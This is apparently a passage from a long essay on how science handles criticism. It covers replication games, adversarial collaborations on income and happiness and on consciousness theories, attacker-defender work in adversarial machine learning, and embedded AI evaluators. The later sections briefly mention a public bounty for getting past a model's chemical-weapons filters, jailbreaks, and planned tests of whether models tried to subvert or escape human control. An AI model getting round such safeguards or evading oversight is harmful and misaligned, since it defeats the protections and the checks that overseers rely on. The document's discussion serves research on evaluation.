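Relations between the teams and the authors have mostly been good. About 95% of authors replied, and around two-thirds of teams said talking to them had improved the report. Disagreements remained over 23% of the papers, a figure based mostly on Brodeur's own judgment. Some were about how much a coding error mattered, but none were about whether it existed.

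Brodeur acknowledges that authors may have stayed calm mainly because their papers did well. Disagreements remained for over 75% of the papers whose authors wrote a formal reply. How authors respond when a report casts doubt on their paper is therefore the better test.

Some of those cases look much like ordinary academic fights. On social media, the Institute for Replication (2025) described one in which an author first declined to reply to a report and later asked to publish a response. The critics answered him, and he answered them. The journal's editors had decided not to retract his paper, but the publisher retracted it anyway, and he disagrees with the retraction. In October 2025, the institute stopped posting about a matter "until the situation is resolved with lawyers", though it continued to release reports. Doing checks routinely seems to make an ordinary one less personal, but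 it can't do much to reassure an author whose paper may be retracted.

### Lehmann's two games

Niklas Lehmann, who signed up for two games, had almost the opposite complaint. He argues in *Replication Games* (Lehmann, 2026) that participants don't feel responsible enough for the work. They are unpaid strangers who may never meet again, so they have little reason to make up for a teammate who does nothing.

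Before the first game, the institute put Lehmann in a team that planned to use unfamiliar statistical software. The team was slow to choose a paper, and Lehmann dropped out at the last minute. At the second game, one of Lehmann's four teammates was very well prepared, one was unprepared, one had joined too late to prepare and one didn't come. Half a day in, an organizer told them that another team was working on the same paper by mistake. The organizers had known for a couple of hours but hoped that the teams would take different approaches. Both teams had made exactly the same changes, which made much of the work redundant. Lehmann heard nothing from the institute afterward about finishing the report.

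Mikola agreed with much of this. He said the institute depends on whoever signs up, and that running this event jointly with another organization had caused complications. He was also trying out follow-up conversations with teams a week or so after each game.

This is one person's account of two events, and Lehmann attended only one of them, though people from other teams described similar problems at dinner. Most teams seem to finish. Of those at the first two games in 2022, 85% had completed a report within a year. It may not be unusual for two teams to work on the same paper. UKRN, a British network that promotes reproducible research, hosted an online game in December 2024 with 15 teams and only 13 papers.

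Still, Lehmann's criticism is a reason to be cautious about favorable reports, because a team with only one prepared member will probably miss things that a stronger team would catch. Lehmann suggested more prestigious games, open only to teams that had already done good work, but worried that these could tempt people to attack famous papers unfairly. Lehmann later decided that two attempts were too few to judge by and planned to attend another game.

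### Who pays for it

Participants are unpaid, but they get experience, contacts and co-authorship of a paper that combines many reports. Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council supported the 2026 study. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has also supported the institute.

Brodeur told Klemin, whose article Coefficient Giving published, that traditional funders at first turned the institute down because checking old results scored zero for novelty. In 2022 Coefficient Giving hired the institute to check research behind grants it was considering. The institute still paid researchers $5,000 per study then. Coefficient Giving later began supporting the institute's wider work.

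Jordan Dworkin, who recommended the funder's most recent grant to the institute, thinks the checks could also deter bad research. He argues that an author who faces a 50% chance of having a paper checked has much less reason to run ten analyses and report only the best. The real chance is lower, because in 2023 the institute aimed to check a quarter of the empirical papers in 11 leading journals, and most journals were not on its list.

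Nobody has yet shown that the games have changed how economists behave. In the 12 journals in the 2026 study, the share of papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021, before the first game. The journals' own rules probably explain more of that increase.

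## Two adversarial collaborations: income and happiness, and theories of consciousness

The replication games keep critics and authors apart, and an organizer passes messages between them. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides must agree on a test and write the paper together. Kahneman came to prefer this approach after years of what he called "angry science", in which critics caricature a rival's position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. He found angry science so demeaning that he stopped replying to hostile papers.

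Kahneman had also learned how easily scientists explain away results that contradict their theories. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. They took turns designing experiments that the other's theory seemed unable to explain, and agreed beforehand on what the results would mean. Whoever lost quickly found a reason why the result fitted their theory after all. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", meaning that people find it much easier to see what is wrong with a test once they know the result.

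### Eight rules

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, drew up eight suggestions from their experiments on Linda the bank teller:

1. Anyone tempted to write a critique should consider proposing joint research instead, with a trusted colleague as arbiter if the disagreement is deep.
2. The two sides agree on a first study. They say which results would change their minds and how they would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter writes this down.
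3. If they disagree about unpublished data, they repeat that study as part of the first one.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
5. Everyone signs a joint article. If they still disagree, each side adds a discussion of a fixed length.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
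7. Everyone works quickly, to agreed deadlines.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

The fourth rule gives the loser one chance to test a new explanation instead of merely asserting it. No rule requires the participants to describe each other's views fairly, but a rival who has to sign the article is unlikely to accept a caricature.

Mellers and colleagues thought the method was new. A few months later, the journal acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar in a joint 1988 study on goal-setting.

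### Two ways to measure happiness

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup poll of Americans. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of it. Richer people reported better days, but only up to a household income of about $75,000 a year. People in the top two income groups, $90,000 to $120,000 and above $120,000, gave practically the same answers.

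The famous figure of $75,000 was only the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 group, where the rise seemed to stop. People in the poll also rated their lives as a whole from 0 to 10, and those ratings kept rising with income. Kahneman and his co-author, the economist Angus Deaton, concluded that a high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

Matthew Killingsworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, measured happiness with a phone app that asked people "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, typically three times a day for several weeks. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and he converted each answer to a number from 0 to 100. He collected about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021), he reported that average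 happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000 a year. He also objected that the earlier study had measured remembered feelings, which may differ from what people felt at the time.

Both studies used the logarithm of income, so going from $30,000 to $60,000 counts as much as going from $150,000 to $300,000. Killingsworth found that happiness rose in a straight line on this scale, so each extra dollar mattered less as people got richer.

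### How a yes-or-no question hits a ceiling

Suppose researchers survey five people at each of three incomes. Each person's happiness is a number from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 answers yes to "Were you happy for much of yesterday?"

| Household income | Happiness of the five people | Average | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 30, 45, 60, 70, 80 | 57 | 60% |
| $100,000 | 40, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 64 | 80% |
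| $300,000 | 40, 60, 71, 84, 95 | 70 | 80% |

The question shows the difference between $30,000 and $100,000, because one more person is above 50. It doesn't show the difference between $100,000 and $300,000. Four of the five people at $100,000 already say yes, and the happier people at $300,000 can only give the same answer. Only the least happy person's answer could still improve, and that person is at 40 in both groups. Researchers who saw only the last column would conclude that happiness stops rising at $100,000, when it stops rising only for the least happy.

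Similarly, people with high incomes in the Gallup data already averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, compare the questions to a memory test that can show how severe someone's dementia is but can't rank healthy people, because nearly all of them pass. The Gallup questions likewise measured unhappiness fairly well but happiness badly.

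### The joint reanalysis

Killingsworth and Kahneman asked Mellers to facilitate, and collected no new data. Kahneman accepted that asking people how they felt at the moment was the better method, and that average happiness therefore kept rising with income. Killingsworth accepted that the plateau in the Gallup data was real and that a good study should also find it. They guessed that the plateau was hidden in Killingsworth's data among the unhappiest people.

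To test this, they first adjusted the old threshold for inflation. Happiness had stopped rising in an income group whose upper limit was $90,000, or about $97,000 after the adjustment, so they split the data at $100,000. They then looked at percentiles of happiness rather than only the average. The 15th percentile, for example, is the score that 15% of people with a given income fall below. For each percentile, they fitted one line to incomes below $100,000 and another to incomes above it. If a line has slope b, doubling income goes with a gain of b × ln 2, or about 0.69b, on the 100-point scale. Their slopes give the following results.

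| Percentile of happiness | Gain per doubling of income, below $100,000 | Gain per doubling of income, above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 15th | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 20th | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 25th | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 30th | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Above $100,000, the gains in happiness at the 5th and 15th percentiles were too small to distinguish from zero. In the middle of the ranking, happiness rose at about the same rate above and below that income. At the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000, which neither side had expected. The slower rise at the bottom and the faster rise at the top roughly canceled out, which helps explain why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

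All these effects are small. The median person with a household income of $250,000 scored only about five points higher than the median person with $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

Kahneman and Killingsworth each admitted a mistake in print. Kahneman and Deaton had applied to everyone a pattern that held only for the unhappiest 15% to 20%, and Killingsworth had not looked beyond the average. Deaton took no part in the collaboration, and a note in the paper warns readers not to assume that he agrees with it.

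### What neither rival had checked

Outsiders soon found problems with the paper, which is subtitled "A conflict resolved". In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024), a letter to the journal, the psychologist Ruben Arslan pointed out that the three authors had split the data at $100,000, a threshold taken from the older study, without testing whether it was the right one. Their method also let happiness jump at $100,000, and it did jump among the unhappiest people, which makes little sense if money stops helping them at that income. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found only weak evidence of any flattening.

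In another paper called *Income and emotional well-being*, the econometrician Mikkel Bennedsen (2024) used the same data but estimated the threshold with a standard statistical method, which put it at around $200,000. Above that, he found that happiness was flat at every level of the ranking, including among the happiest people. This would partly revive the plateau that Kahneman had just given up, but at a much higher income. However, only about 9% of the people in the data earned more than $200,000, and Bennedsen thought the question needed more research.

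Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, made a more basic objection. According to the joint paper, the suffering of "the unhappy group" diminishes as income rises to $100,000 but very little beyond that. But in the example above, the people who score 40 at $100,000 and at $300,000 are different people. Nobody observed what happened when an unhappy person got richer. The richer person might have been even unhappier on a lower income, or the two might differ in health or age, which the analysis did not account for.

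Advocates of adversarial collaboration often argue that each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely. Mayo's *Severity and adversarial collaborations* quotes a recent article by Ceci and colleagues to this effect. The income study suggests that this motive works only where the rivals disagree. Neither Killingsworth nor Kahneman had any reason to attack the $100,000 threshold, because both had accepted it. Arslan also called the joint paper's account "conciliatory, but only thinly linked" to the statistics. Rivals who must sign one paper may find it easier to accept a result that makes both partly right.

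Outsiders could find these problems because Killingsworth had posted each participant's average happiness and income online. The collaboration reduced the disagreement between the two scientists, but hostile critics still needed to check its work.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate project was much larger and used mostly neutral researchers to collect and analyze the data. It was one of five collaborations on consciousness that, according to Kahneman, the Templeton Foundation was funding with a total of $20 million.

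It compared two theories of how brain activity gives rise to experience. According to integrated information theory, a network of neurons is conscious to the extent that it can influence itself as a whole, in a way that any division into separate parts would destroy. The theory's supporters call the amount of this influence phi, and think the network with the most phi lies mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it to many regions at once. Its supporters think that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important, and that each broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

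Leading supporters of both theories helped design the tests. Stanislas Dehaene, who supports global neuronal workspace theory, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who support integrated information theory, co-authored the published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

The results came out in *Nature* in April 2025. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 people with three recording methods:

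- **Functional MRI** (120 people) tracks blood flow. It locates activity precisely but responds slowly.
- **Magnetoencephalography**, or MEG (102 people), measures magnetic fields outside the head. It can follow rapid changes, but it is less certain where they come from.
- **Intracranial EEG** (34 people) uses electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. It is precise about both time and place, but only where a patient has electrodes.

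Everyone did the same task, which was to watch a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes and look out for a few specific targets. Each picture stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward, though the direction never mattered for the task. The pictures were easy to see, so supporters of a theory could not blame a failed prediction on people barely noticing them.

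At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For MRI and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their analysis and tested the predictions on the rest. The theorists took no part in data collection or analysis.

### Which predictions failed

The two camps and the neutral researchers had fixed three main predictions for each theory, and what would count as a failure.

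| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | At the back, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing. **Confirmed** | In the prefrontal cortex too. **Confirmed for the type of picture, but mostly not for the direction it faced** |
| What happens over time | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does. **Confirmed for some features** | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. **Found only when it appeared** |
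| Which regions synchronize | Regions at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. **Not found** | The prefrontal cortex and the regions that recognize faces or objects, briefly. **Not found with the planned measure** |

For the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to work out from brain activity what a person was seeing. It told faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using prefrontal electrodes, where guessing would give 50%. For the direction of a face, where guessing would give 33%, it was right about 95% of the time with the electrodes at the back but did no better than chance with the prefrontal ones. Prefrontal MEG data gave 35%, and even that small improvement over chance may have come from signals leaking forward from the back. People plainly saw which way the faces were turned, so this is awkward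 for a theory in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts whatever a person is conscious of.

The missing second ignition was a bigger problem for the workspace theory. When a picture is replaced by a blank screen, the viewer's experience changes, so the theory predicts a new broadcast. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain this, because many of those prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas picked up the disappearance.

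Integrated information theory barely passed the test on timing. Of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was visible. Information about which way a face was turned was weak from the start and faded after half a second, though people could still see the face.

The theory failed most clearly on synchronization. Its supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized throughout the experience, but the researchers found only brief synchronization at the wrong frequencies. Supporters have a reasonable excuse, since only 12 electrodes happened to be in the early visual areas that this prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But MEG, which covers the whole head, did not show the predicted pattern either.

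The workspace theory failed the same test on the measure everyone had agreed on. An alternative measure, which the researchers tried afterward, did show the brief connection that the theory's supporters expected. That result deserves less weight, because the purpose of agreeing on a measure was to stop people from searching for a more favorable one once they had seen the results.

### The replies, and a charge of pseudoscience

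The neutral researchers refused to name a winner. The theorists wrote their own interpretations to accompany the results, and workspace supporters have since published another, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Neither camp treats the question as settled, and Koch, Tononi and the workspace supporter Lionel Naccache co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a plan for further tests on mice and non-human primates.

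Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. The study's design let them keep their theories without breaking that promise. Nobody knows how to measure phi in a human brain, so the study tested where and when each theory's supporters expected brain activity, not the theory's mathematical core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could predict activity in a different part of the brain without changing the core.

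Other projects may have the same problem. INTREPID, another collaboration on consciousness, looked for tests on which every theory made a prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports part of that work, warns that this approach can lead to compromises that test only peripheral predictions.

The angriest dispute began outside the collaboration. In September 2023, a few months after the project's first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had not tested its core. They also found some of the theory's implications absurd, including that an inactive grid of electronic logic gates could be conscious. David Chalmers, a philosopher who took part in the Cogitate project, replied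 that the theory had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was disproportionate.

The results partly support each side. Supporters of the theory named an observation that would count against it, and the researchers then failed to find what the theory required, which is unusual for pseudoscience. But the letter's signatories were right that a failed prediction about synchronization does not count against the definition of consciousness as phi. The workspace theory has much the same problem, because its core idea is also hard to test directly.

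The project has released recordings, described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so outsiders can now check at least part of the work.

### How often anyone finishes or changes their mind

Adversarial collaborations are rare, and attackers and defenders in machine learning hardly ever try them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, searched for published projects, asked colleagues for more and found 18, the oldest from 1988. They probably missed some, especially unpublished ones.

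Isch and colleagues wrote to all 87 people involved, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, answered questions about the experience. When asked whether they or their adversary had changed their views, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results favored the other side. Five people complained that their adversary had not changed enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

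The experience was better than many scientists would expect. Most people reported little or no personal conflict, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would do so only under particular conditions. Most thought the work was better than their other research.

These answers can't show how often such projects finish, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly had. One of the 18 projects had broken up, and its two sides published separate papers. People who suspect that their theory is weak may also never agree to take part, so the people who answered were the ones most likely to review the collaborations well.

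The answers also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A better method is to record their confidence before and after they see the results. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026) did something close to this, using an AI tool to help two camps state their claims precisely. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. That is encouraging, but the study covered only one dispute and did not compare its approach with an ordinary adversarial collaboration.

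### Narrower claims

Kahneman argued that adversarial collaboration is worthwhile even if rivals mostly keep their views, because other scientists can see which theory is in trouble when its author can't. His example was behavioral priming, the idea that subtle cues change how people act, such as that thinking about old age makes them walk more slowly. Its main researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to bet their careers on it.

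This is a good argument that science can advance without researchers admitting they were wrong, but it does little to support adversarial collaboration. Outsiders discredited priming mainly by trying and failing to replicate the studies. Kahneman had urged priming researchers to replicate one another's work, but almost none agreed.

A stronger argument is that the claims themselves change. After the Linda experiments, Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions. Kahneman also narrowed his claim about income from everyone to the unhappiest fifth. Critics could then attack this narrower claim precisely, as Arslan and Bennedsen did. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2026) tested whether conservatives are more reluctant than others to revise their beliefs. It found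 very small and inconsistent effects, and concluded that broad claims of a strong link were probably unwarranted. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that results tend to show both sides "were perhaps exaggerating beforehand".

But an author can also narrow a claim just to escape unfavorable evidence. We can distinguish this from a real refinement by checking whether the new version makes a risky prediction. The income claim did, and it may well turn out to be wrong. If workspace supporters now say that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what people experience, they will need to specify in advance which parts, or the theory will be harder to test.

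Progress is also slow. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein spent six or seven years on a joint paper about when to trust experts' intuition. They agreed on three conditions for trusting it, but still disagreed about how much they admired expert intuition. *Notes From an Extended Adversarial Collaboration* describes several years of joint studies by three laboratories on a single question, how people hold letters in memory while doing arithmetic.

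The method also needs the consent of the people under criticism. Kahneman once argued that every replication should be an adversarial collaboration, which made him unpopular with replicators, who thought a published method should be clear enough to repeat without consulting the author. The replicators had the better case. Kahneman once offered to collaborate with two critics, and both declined, one because a controversy would be more interesting. Authors with something to hide have a much stronger reason to refuse. Ariely would not let Hyndman and Bisin publish their analysis of the old deadline data, so a rule that required his cooperation would have protected the deadline paper.

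## Why attackers and defenders in machine learning rarely work together

Nobody seems to have counted how often an attacker and a defender in machine learning have tested a defense and published the result together. In the large studies that broke defenses, many of the designers answered questions, shared code or checked the attacks, but they did not plan the tests with the attackers.

The same people often both attack and defend, as Mądry and Sitawarin have, so hostility between two camps can't be the main reason attackers and defenders rarely work together. Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, has also done both. According to *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the plan for a contest that Kurakin helped organize, Kurakin showed that adversarial examples can work in the physical world and developed adversarial training for large image collections.

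### A contest with 107 defenses

Kurakin had led an earlier contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). It had three tracks, for attacks that caused any wrong answer, attacks that caused a particular wrong answer, and defenses. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran 156 attacks and 107 defenses against one another on 5,000 photographs they had kept secret.

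For each batch of photographs, the organizers limited changes to 4, 8, 12 or 16 color levels out of 255. If an attack exceeded the limit, they brought the altered image back within it, so nobody could object that an attack had broken the rules.

| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy across all attacks | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
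| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The contest ranked defenses by their average accuracy, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. When each defense is scored against the attack that worked best on it, the 24th-place defense has an accuracy of 53.6%, well above the winner's, and no other entry scored higher.

Even the last column overstates how well the defenses worked, because the attackers had to write their programs without seeing the defenses they would face. The second-place team resized and padded images at random, a method that Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero accuracy a few months later, once they could study it. Athalye and Carlini did the same to the winning method in 2018. The contest had fair rules and independent attackers, but it did not include adaptive attacks.

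### An open challenge and shared rules

Mądry's group went further in 2017 by inviting anyone to attack two of its own models, one for handwritten digits and one for small color photographs. The group published its code and the limit on how much attackers could change each image, and ranked the attacks publicly. It kept the trained models secret at first but later released them to give attackers full knowledge. Athalye and colleagues reduced the color model's accuracy to 47%, and years of stronger attacks lowered it only to about 44%. Few designers would be confident enough to issue such an invitation, so the result is weak evidence about defenses in general.

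Mądry, Kurakin and several attackers wrote a set of guidelines together, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They kept the author list open, ordered it by contribution, and put the text online for others to improve.

They ask designers to state a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also ask designers to try as hard as they can to defeat their own defense, and to release the exact model they tested.

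Attackers have to keep to the stated threat model. Suppose a designer claims that a model withstands any total change to an image of up to 1.5. An attacker who limits only the change to each pixel, and exceeds 1.5 in total, may have found something useful but has not broken the defense.

The guidelines also include a checklist of common mistakes. One item is to confirm that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when an attacker can make very large changes, a check that would have exposed the problem in Verma and Swami's results. But Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically and note that Mądry's own defense, one of the strongest at the time, does not satisfy every item.

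Rivals in an adversarial collaboration have to negotiate what counts as a fair test. The guidelines settle much of this for everyone, which may be one reason individual attackers and defenders rarely negotiate.

### Five possible explanations

The best-supported explanation is that attackers mainly need working code and little other help. In the 2018 study, according to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. By 2020 code was much easier to get, so attackers had even less reason to work with designers. Designers in the 2020 study could confirm the breaks without having helped to plan them.

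Researchers also say that independent attackers test defenses better. Kurakin and colleagues considered a contest between independent teams "a much better simulation of a real-life security scenario" than designers' tests of their own work. Carlini and colleagues add that people who have worked hard on a defense can easily assume it works when standard attacks fail. The 2020 breaks support this, since they succeeded where the designers' own adaptive attacks had failed. This is a good reason to bring in an outsider, but it doesn't explain why the outsider and the designers shouldn't publish together. Readers might trust an attacker less if the designers' names were on the same paper, but that is conjecture.

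There is less evidence that researchers avoid joint work because separate papers earn more credit. TSAIL, a six-member team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks of the 2017 contest but published its defense and attack separately, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). But each method could stand alone, and nobody has shown that the prospect of a second paper led anyone to turn down a joint project.

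A designer whose defense is broken before publication may also have nothing left to publish. This is a plausible conjecture, but it would be hard to check because abandoned defenses leave no record. If designers ask attackers for help and then drop the defenses that fail, joint work is more common than it appears from published papers.

Conference deadlines seem to be the weakest explanation, which is also conjecture. The 2018 attackers finished soon after ICLR announced its accepted papers, and teams in the 2017 contest had about three months, so an attacker could often finish in the time available. Agreeing on a joint paper might take longer than the attack itself, but that matters only if a joint paper would add something.

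### Paid testers, bounties and embedded evaluators

AI companies have stronger reasons to cooperate with critics, because outsiders can't download most of their models and need permission to see internal records. Some hire outside testers, and others offer bounties, which are payments to anyone who finds a particular kind of flaw. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past filters meant to stop its model from answering questions about chemical weapons, and paid $55,000 to people who succeeded. A bounty resembles Mądry's challenge, except that the company may restrict what participants can publish.

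Embedded evaluators work inside the company they assess. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no equity in the company. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms.

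In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. The other assessors have more control over what they publish.

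| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator publishes | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, as announced | Its own assessments, with no company veto | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
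| Transluce at OpenAI | One report, under its own editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

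Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, including any that aren't made public.

An embedded evaluator can disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the company's February report, before the embedded arrangement. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support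 its own conclusion.

Outsiders have trouble checking METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR could still give its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

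A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report, saying the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". By contrast, anyone could rerun the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used to break defenses.

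In these arrangements, the company doesn't sign the evaluator's report or promise to accept its result, so they aren't full adversarial collaborations. Apollo Research's plan comes closest. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by a developer. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert human control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

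Such claims are much harder to test than a claim about pixels. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't usually make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo and OpenAI will therefore need a shared definition of subversion before they can agree on whether it happened.

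### A joint test of a defense

An adversarial collaboration on an image defense would be easier to arrange. Suppose the designers of the hypothetical photograph classifier agree to work with a critic. They had reported 60% accuracy when each color value could change by at most 8 levels.

1. The designers stop changing the model and hand over everything, including the code. They predict that accuracy will stay above 55%.
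2. An attacker with no stake in the defense gets four weeks and a fixed amount of computing. Both sides write down which results would change their minds.
3. An arbiter runs the attack on 10,000 photographs that neither side has seen and checks that every change is within the limit.
4. If the attack succeeds, the designers can repair the defense once, and the attacker gets the same budget again.
5. Both sides sign one paper, whatever the result, and describe the attacks that failed as well as those that worked.

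Suppose accuracy falls to 58% after a day, 41% after a week and 39% after four weeks. The designers' prediction would be wrong, and an ordinary attack paper would have shown that too. But the joint paper would also show how much work the attack took. Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied only whether they could break each defense, not how hard it was to break, and left attacks that need fewer resources for future research.

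If accuracy instead stayed at 57%, the paper would record a serious attempt that failed, which is useful evidence that attackers working alone may have little reason to write up. It would not prove the defense secure, because a real attacker could spend more than four weeks. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense offers no true security if someone can beat it with a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. The joint paper should therefore claim only that the defense withstood a stated amount of effort.

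For most image defenses, these benefits probably wouldn't justify weeks of negotiation. A joint test would add more for language models, where people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. The two sides could agree in advance which answers count as harmful and who will judge them, so the designers couldn't later dismiss a successful jailbreak as harmless. Other attackers should still be free to test the defense after publication, because the two sides might share a mistaken assumption, as Kahneman and Killingsworth did about the $100,000 threshold.

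## Where a critique can be published

A critic working alone doesn't need the designers' consent, as a joint test would, only somewhere to publish. In a hypothetical case, a medical journal publishes a trial in January in which 60 patients did breathing exercises and 60 did not. Blood pressure fell much more in the breathing group. In June a statistician opens the trial's data file and finds that the records of 20 patients in that group are exact copies of 20 others, with the same age, weight and readings. Without the copies, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The statistician can't tell whether someone pasted the rows by accident or invented the patients.

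The statistician can publish the finding or ask the journal to act on it.

| Channel | Who decides whether it appears | What a reader of the trial sees | Must the trial's authors answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal comment | The editors, sometimes after peer review | A link to the comment, if the journal adds one | No, but most do |
| PubPeer | The critic, within the site's rules | Nothing on the journal's page | No |
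| Blog | The critic | Nothing on the journal's page | No |
| arXiv rebuttal | Moderators, without peer review | Nothing on the journal's page | No |
| Expression of concern | The editors | A warning attached to the paper | Editors usually ask, but can act without an answer |
| Retraction | The editors or publisher | A notice, and usually a mark on the paper itself | Editors usually ask, but can act without an answer |

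### A comment in the journal

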